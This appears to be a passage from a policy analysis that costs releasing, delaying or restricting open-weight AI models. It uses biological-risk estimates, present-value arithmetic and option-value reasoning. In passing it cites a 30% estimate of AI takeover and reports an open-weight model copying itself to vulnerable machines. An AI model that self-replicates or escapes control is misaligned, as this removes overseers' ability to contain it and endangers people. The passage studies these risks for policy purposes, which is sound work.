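| Replacing devices that cannot get updates | Defence | No |
| Stockpiling masks | Defence | Partly |
| Screening DNA orders everywhere | Avoidance | No, but existing screening can improve |
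| Making a vaccine for an unknown virus | Defence | No |

When a full defence would take too long, defenders can often put a partial one in place in time. A hospital that cannot replace an old scanner within seven months may be able to disconnect it from the internet in a day. A water company can practise running its pumps by hand while it waits for new control software. These measures are less convenient than a replacement, and staff may drop them once the urgency fades, so the hospital still needs a new scanner.

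## A worked costing of release, delay and lasting restriction

A seven-month delay gives a hospital time to practise recovering from an attack, but it also keeps a useful model from everybody else during that time. To choose between releasing a model, delaying it and restricting it for good, a developer or government has to measure harms and benefits in the same units. Very few people have tried this for open-weight models.

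### Greenblatt's estimate for biological weapons

The closest published attempt is *When is it important that open-weight models aren’t released?* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt. In 2025 Anthropic said it could not rule out that its model Claude Opus 4 would significantly help people with basic technical training to make biological weapons. If companies published the weights of models that could give this much help, Greenblatt expects about 100,000 more deaths a year than if such models stayed closed and had good safeguards. He values each life at $1 million to $10 million, which includes wider economic damage, so the cost is $100 billion to $1 trillion a year.

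Most of the deaths in Greenblatt's estimate come from a small chance of a pandemic like COVID-19, which by his count killed about 30 million people. He thinks open models of this kind would raise that chance by "somewhat more than 0.1%" a year. But a 0.1% chance of 30 million deaths averages only 30,000 a year. To reach 100,000, the chance has to be about 0.33%, or some attacks have to be much worse than COVID-19. For example, adding a 0.01% chance of 700 million deaths would bring the average to 100,000. Greenblatt describes the harm as heavy-tailed and worries that one famous attack could inspire others, so his figures may be consistent, but he doesn't show how he combined them. These are averages, and most years would have no such deaths.

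He doubts that ordinary economic benefits could make up for this, because open weights would have to raise economic output by 0.1% to 1% compared with offering the same model as a hosted service. He still thinks such releases probably do more good than harm, because he is more worried about AI systems taking control from humans. He puts the chance of that at roughly 30%, and expects takeover and other causes to kill perhaps 20% of humanity on average. Open weights let researchers outside the AI companies study and retrain capable models, and they make the public more aware of what AI can do.

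Twenty percent of humanity is about 1.6 billion people. On Greenblatt's figures, a year of open release breaks even if it lowers that expected toll by one part in 16,000. Nobody could measure an effect that small, and an equal effect in the other direction would make the releases far worse. Greenblatt accepts that open models may also speed up the development of more dangerous ones. His conclusion therefore depends much more on whether open weights raise or lower the risk of takeover than on how many people bioterrorists might kill.

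One reader objected that safety researchers had hardly used the weights of the largest DeepSeek models and mostly worked with much smaller ones. If so, developers could withhold only their largest models and keep most of the research benefit until small models became dangerous too. Others in the discussion expected researchers to use larger models as the tools improved.

Greenblatt won't campaign for these releases, because they would mean "a large tax in blood" for an uncertain gain. He also advises people who worry mainly about AI takeover not to campaign against them, since he thinks the releases probably help on balance and open models have many supporters. But he wants people to hold companies to their safety promises.

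He expected to change his mind about models that could make AI research about 1.5 times as fast, or spread and sustain themselves without human help. Researchers have since seen an open-weight model copy itself to vulnerable machines, which meets part of the second condition, so his 2025 verdict may not apply to the best open models of late 2026.

### Other estimates of the biological risk

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti 2025) models attacks by individuals or very small groups. It multiplies the number of people who could engineer a dangerous virus by the chance that one of them tries, the chance that the attack starts an epidemic, and the number of people an epidemic would kill. If AI let another 10% of science graduates make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helped them plan, the number of capable people would rise from 89,000 to 981,000. The yearly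 chance of an epidemic would rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, and expected deaths from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. Righetti values the 12,000 additional deaths at about $100 billion. Eleven reviewers estimated a smaller increase in expected deaths, from 2,000 to 8,000 a year.

Righetti's estimate looks much lower than Greenblatt's partly because its central figures are medians of a very wide range. With AI's help, the 90% range runs from 1,200 to 305,000 deaths a year. A cost calculation needs the average, which the highest values pull up. If the uncertainty is roughly symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, the averages are about four times the medians, and AI adds about 50,000 deaths a year. The remaining gap between the two estimates is small given the uncertainty. Righetti's estimate covers any AI without safeguards, so it measures the effect of open weights only if closed models' safeguards work.

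For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts estimated the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. Their median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. It fell back to 0.4% if frontier models had to be closed, companies protected them against jailbreaking, and the law required DNA sellers to screen customers and orders.

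Those measures together would lower the risk by 0.85 percentage points. That would prevent an expected 850 deaths a year if each epidemic killed 100,000 people, and 255,000 if each killed as many as COVID-19. The experts judged the measures as a package, so nobody can tell how much of the reduction comes from closing the weights. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates for 2028 after seeing the results of a trial of how much language models help people with laboratory work.

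### An illustrative calculation

This example uses invented figures and leaves out pandemics at first. Suppose that publishing a model adds $50 billion a year indefinitely to the cost of misuse, including fraud, extortion and the defences against them. This figure excludes costs that would have occurred with older models alone.

To compare costs in different years, economists convert them to a present value, the sum today that they consider equally large. At a discount rate of 3% a year, a dollar of harm next year counts as about 97 cents today, and a dollar of harm in 23 years as about 50 cents. If H is the yearly harm and r the discount rate, three formulas cover most of the cases:

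- A harm that continues forever has a present value of H/r.
- Delaying it by T years saves (H/r)(1 − e^(−rT)), which for a short delay is close to H × T.
- If the delay also lowers the later level by a share f, it saves another f(H/r)e^(−rT).

The first formula gives $50 billion divided by 0.03, or about $1,670 billion. A six-month delay that leads to the same end state saves only about $25 billion of this, or 1.5%. If defenders use the six months to make misuse settle 10% lower, the delay saves about $164 billion more. A restriction with a 1% chance of preventing the spread altogether avoids about $17 billion in expected harm.

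Benefits should be counted the same way. If the open model would be worth $60 billion a year to its users, a six-month delay costs them about $30 billion. Preventing the spread altogether would eliminate all the benefits, so a 1% chance of doing so costs $20 billion. The last row of the table shows a lasting international restriction that prevents 30% of the misuse, loses 20% of the benefits and costs $2 billion a year to enforce. The table gives present values in billions of dollars, compared with immediate release.

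| Decision | Harm avoided | Benefits lost and enforcement | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-month delay, same end state | 25 | 30 | −5 |
| Six-month delay, misuse 10% lower for the next five years | 48 | 30 | 18 |
| Six-month delay, misuse 10% lower forever | 189 | 30 | 159 |
| 1% chance of preventing the spread | 17 | 20 | −3 |
| Lasting restriction | 500 | 467 | 33 |

Even a small effect can have a large estimated value if it is assumed to be permanent. The 10% reduction is worth $164 billion if it lasts forever, but only about $23 billion if it lasts five years, which may be more realistic because old defences keep failing against new models. The value of a permanent reduction also depends heavily on the discount rate. It is almost $500 billion at 1% but only $69 billion at 7%, whereas the short delay saves about $25 billion at any ordinary rate.

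### What open models are worth

In 2025 the direct savings from open models were far below $60 billion a year. *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) studied OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models and handles just under 1% of the market. Closed models cost about six times as much as open ones on average, yet processed 80% of the text. If customers had switched whenever an open model was both cheaper and better on standard tests, they would have saved about $24.8 billion worldwide that year.

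They didn't switch, so they never got most of that benefit. Nagle and Yue also estimated how much more the existing users of open models would have paid if they had needed closed ones, and got $350 million to $1.23 billion. A restriction takes away only the benefits people would have had, so this lower estimate is the better starting point for 2025. But Nagle and Yue attribute the price gap mainly to competition, so part of what customers save is a transfer of profit from the closed companies, which a government should not count as a gain to society.

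In other ways the estimate is too low, because it leaves out the models people run on their own machines, the products they build by fine-tuning, and the knowledge that spreads to other developers. Nagle and Yue think these missing benefits could be larger than the ones they measured. Use of open models has also grown. By August 2026, eight of the ten models processing the most text on OpenRouter had open weights, according to Mozilla, which campaigns for openness. But OpenRouter's customers are unusually willing to try alternatives, and Kulp (2026) found in *Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches* that open models were still far from the norm in large companies.

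Open models would have to save users nearly fifty times the upper estimate for 2025 to reach $60 billion through direct savings alone. Any shortfall would have to come from benefits that nobody has priced. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) lists outside scrutiny of models, research, wider adoption, and a spread of power beyond a few countries and companies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds privacy, because users can keep sensitive data on their own devices. It also notes that leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, so groups with little money cannot build their own.

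Privacy mattered when Hugging Face investigated its break-in. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) describes how the company used an open model to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attackers without sending any of that material to an outside AI provider. A faster investigation can prevent a lot of damage, but one case is not enough to estimate how much damage is prevented in a year.

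The benefits of a release, like its misuse, count only if existing open models don't already make them possible. A farmer whose phone already identifies cassava diseases loses little when a company delays a frontier model. A model's size also limits who benefits directly. Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised chips to run Kimi K3, so a small clinic would have to use it through a hosting company.

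### What restriction costs

Enforcement can be cheap or very expensive, depending on how far a government goes. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that a government serious about keeping dangerous capabilities from the public would have to license releases and restrict even hosted access. They fear that it would need more powers with each new technology. As a historical example, they cite the US government's limits on exports of encryption software and its criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Courts and officials later reversed the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. If the restrictions had stayed, the main cost would have been the businesses that never started, and an enforcement budget would not have included that loss.

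A rule requiring safety tests from a dozen frontier developers would be much less intrusive. The $2 billion a year in the example is probably too much for testing alone and might be too little for policing downloads worldwide.

Restriction can also leave customers dependent on a few companies. Three providers account for about 88% of American companies' use of AI models through direct software connections, according to the World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI turns rented access into owned infrastructure* (2026), whose author works for the AI company Reflection. Nagle and Yue put the whole market at about $35 billion in 2025, so a 10% price rise would have cost customers up to $3.5 billion a year. Most of that would again be a transfer, this time from customers to AI companies.

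AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) focuses more on control. Businesses and public agencies that rent their AI cannot fully inspect it or adapt it to their own work. The article argues for restrictions only where there is good evidence of an unacceptable risk. That standard is reasonable for harms that grow slowly enough to observe, but for an engineered pandemic the evidence might arrive too late.

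Companies' own decisions are a poor guide to these costs. Commey points out that a company selling hosted access profits from restriction whether or not the restriction makes anyone safer. A company that publishes weights can gain users and weaken its competitors while others bear the cost of misuse.

### The value of keeping the choice open

A developer can usually publish a withheld model later, but cannot take back a published one. Economists have studied the same problem in conservation. A government deciding whether to dam a valley can wait and build next year, but it cannot restore the valley after flooding it. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed that this irreversibility gives waiting an extra value. Economists call it quasi-option value, which the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, defines as the value of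 the information gained by delaying an irreversible decision. It exists only if the outcome is uncertain and the decision-maker can learn more by waiting.

Suppose again that a model's benefits are $60 billion a year, but its misuse will cost either $20 billion or $80 billion a year, with equal probability. The expected cost is $50 billion a year, so immediate release has a net present value of $10 billion divided by 0.03, or about $333 billion. Waiting a year and then releasing the model anyway would lose about $10 billion of that.

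Now suppose that tests during the year will show which figure is right. The developer can then publish the model if misuse would cost $20 billion and withhold it if misuse would cost $80 billion. That plan is worth about $647 billion, nearly twice as much as immediate release, because it avoids the bad outcome. The information from the tests is worth about $324 billion. In this example, waiting is still the better choice if the tests are right at least 68% of the time.

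But waiting may not provide the answer. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, explains that Arrow and Fisher assumed the information would arrive whatever the decision-maker did. Laboratory tests of an AI model fit that assumption, but some facts, such as how many criminals will choose to use it, may become clear only after release. A developer who waits without learning anything loses $10 billion a year.

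Hosted access can provide some of the missing evidence, because the developer can watch how people use the model and still withdraw it. Moonshot hosted Kimi K3 for eleven days before publishing the weights, which left very little time to learn. OpenAI published the largest version of GPT-2, an early language model, 264 days after announcing it.

The option also loses value if someone else is likely to publish an equally capable model. If there is a 90% chance that a rival will do so by the end of the year whatever the tests show, the information is worth only a tenth as much, or about $32 billion. That still exceeds the $10 billion cost of waiting. At 97% the two are about equal. Even at 90%, immediate release would be better if defenders needed the model so urgently that a year's delay cost $40 billion.

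Restriction can also be hard to reverse. Customers may move to other suppliers during the delay, researchers may drop projects, and a government may keep its new powers after the danger has passed. An analyst who counts the option value of waiting should subtract any such losses.

### Which inputs reverse the result

In the example, a six-month delay with no lasting effect loses $5 billion. Any one of these changes would make it worthwhile:

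- The model's benefits are less than $50 billion a year.
- The delay permanently lowers misuse by more than 0.3%.
- The delay lowers misuse by 10% for more than about a year.
- The release also adds a pandemic risk worth more than $10 billion a year.

At Greenblatt's values for a life, $10 billion corresponds to 1,000 to 10,000 expected deaths a year. So even the 6,000 extra deaths estimated by Righetti's reviewers could reverse the result, if open weights caused all of them. At the low end of Greenblatt's estimate, $100 billion a year, the same delay would avoid another $50 billion of expected harm.

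The favourable results are just as easy to reverse. The delay that lowers misuse by 10% forever gains $159 billion, but it would lose money if it also permanently lowered benefits by more than about 8%, for example because fewer companies could compete. The lasting restriction would also lose money if enforcement cost more than $3 billion a year rather than the assumed $2 billion, or if it prevented less than 28% of the misuse rather than the assumed 30%. Nobody can currently estimate any of these quantities that precisely.

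The example also assumes that a restriction delays everyone equally. Commey's model drops that assumption. Skilled attackers may steal a model or buy access through intermediaries, which small defenders often can't do. In Commey's illustrative case, skilled attackers take an average of 1.05 years to get an equally useful model under restriction, and ordinary defenders take 1.43 years. After one year, 61% of the attackers and 50% of the defenders have one, so open release at that point would give new capability to the other 39% and 50%. But it would also give almost the full benefit to amateur criminals, who have few other ways to get such a model.

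Commey compares four policies: hosted-only access, early access for selected defenders followed by publication, immediate publication with safeguards, and immediate publication with very few safeguards. Across 2,048 combinations of assumptions, publication with safeguards was best in 44% of cases, early access for defenders in 31%, hosted-only access in 18%, and publication with very few safeguards in 7%. These shares depend on the ranges Commey chose, so they are not probabilities. With wider ranges, hosted-only access was best in 32% of cases.

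Allowing only hosted access was best in 2.5% of cases when the harm from amateur misuse was in the lowest quarter of its range, and in 38% when it was in the highest. The share of cases in which it was best fell from 31.5% to 6.5% as the benefits of openness rose from the lowest quarter of their range to the highest. Commey found that these benefits affected the ranking at least as much as how quickly attackers could find a substitute, although arguments about restriction usually focus on the attackers.

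A developer can also filter dangerous virology out of the training data. Greenblatt guesses that this could cut the biological risk to a half or a third, even though a determined attacker could retrain the model on that material. If the risk costs $100 billion a year and filtering halves it, filtering saves $50 billion every year. A six-month delay saves about the same amount once and keeps the model from everyone in the meantime.
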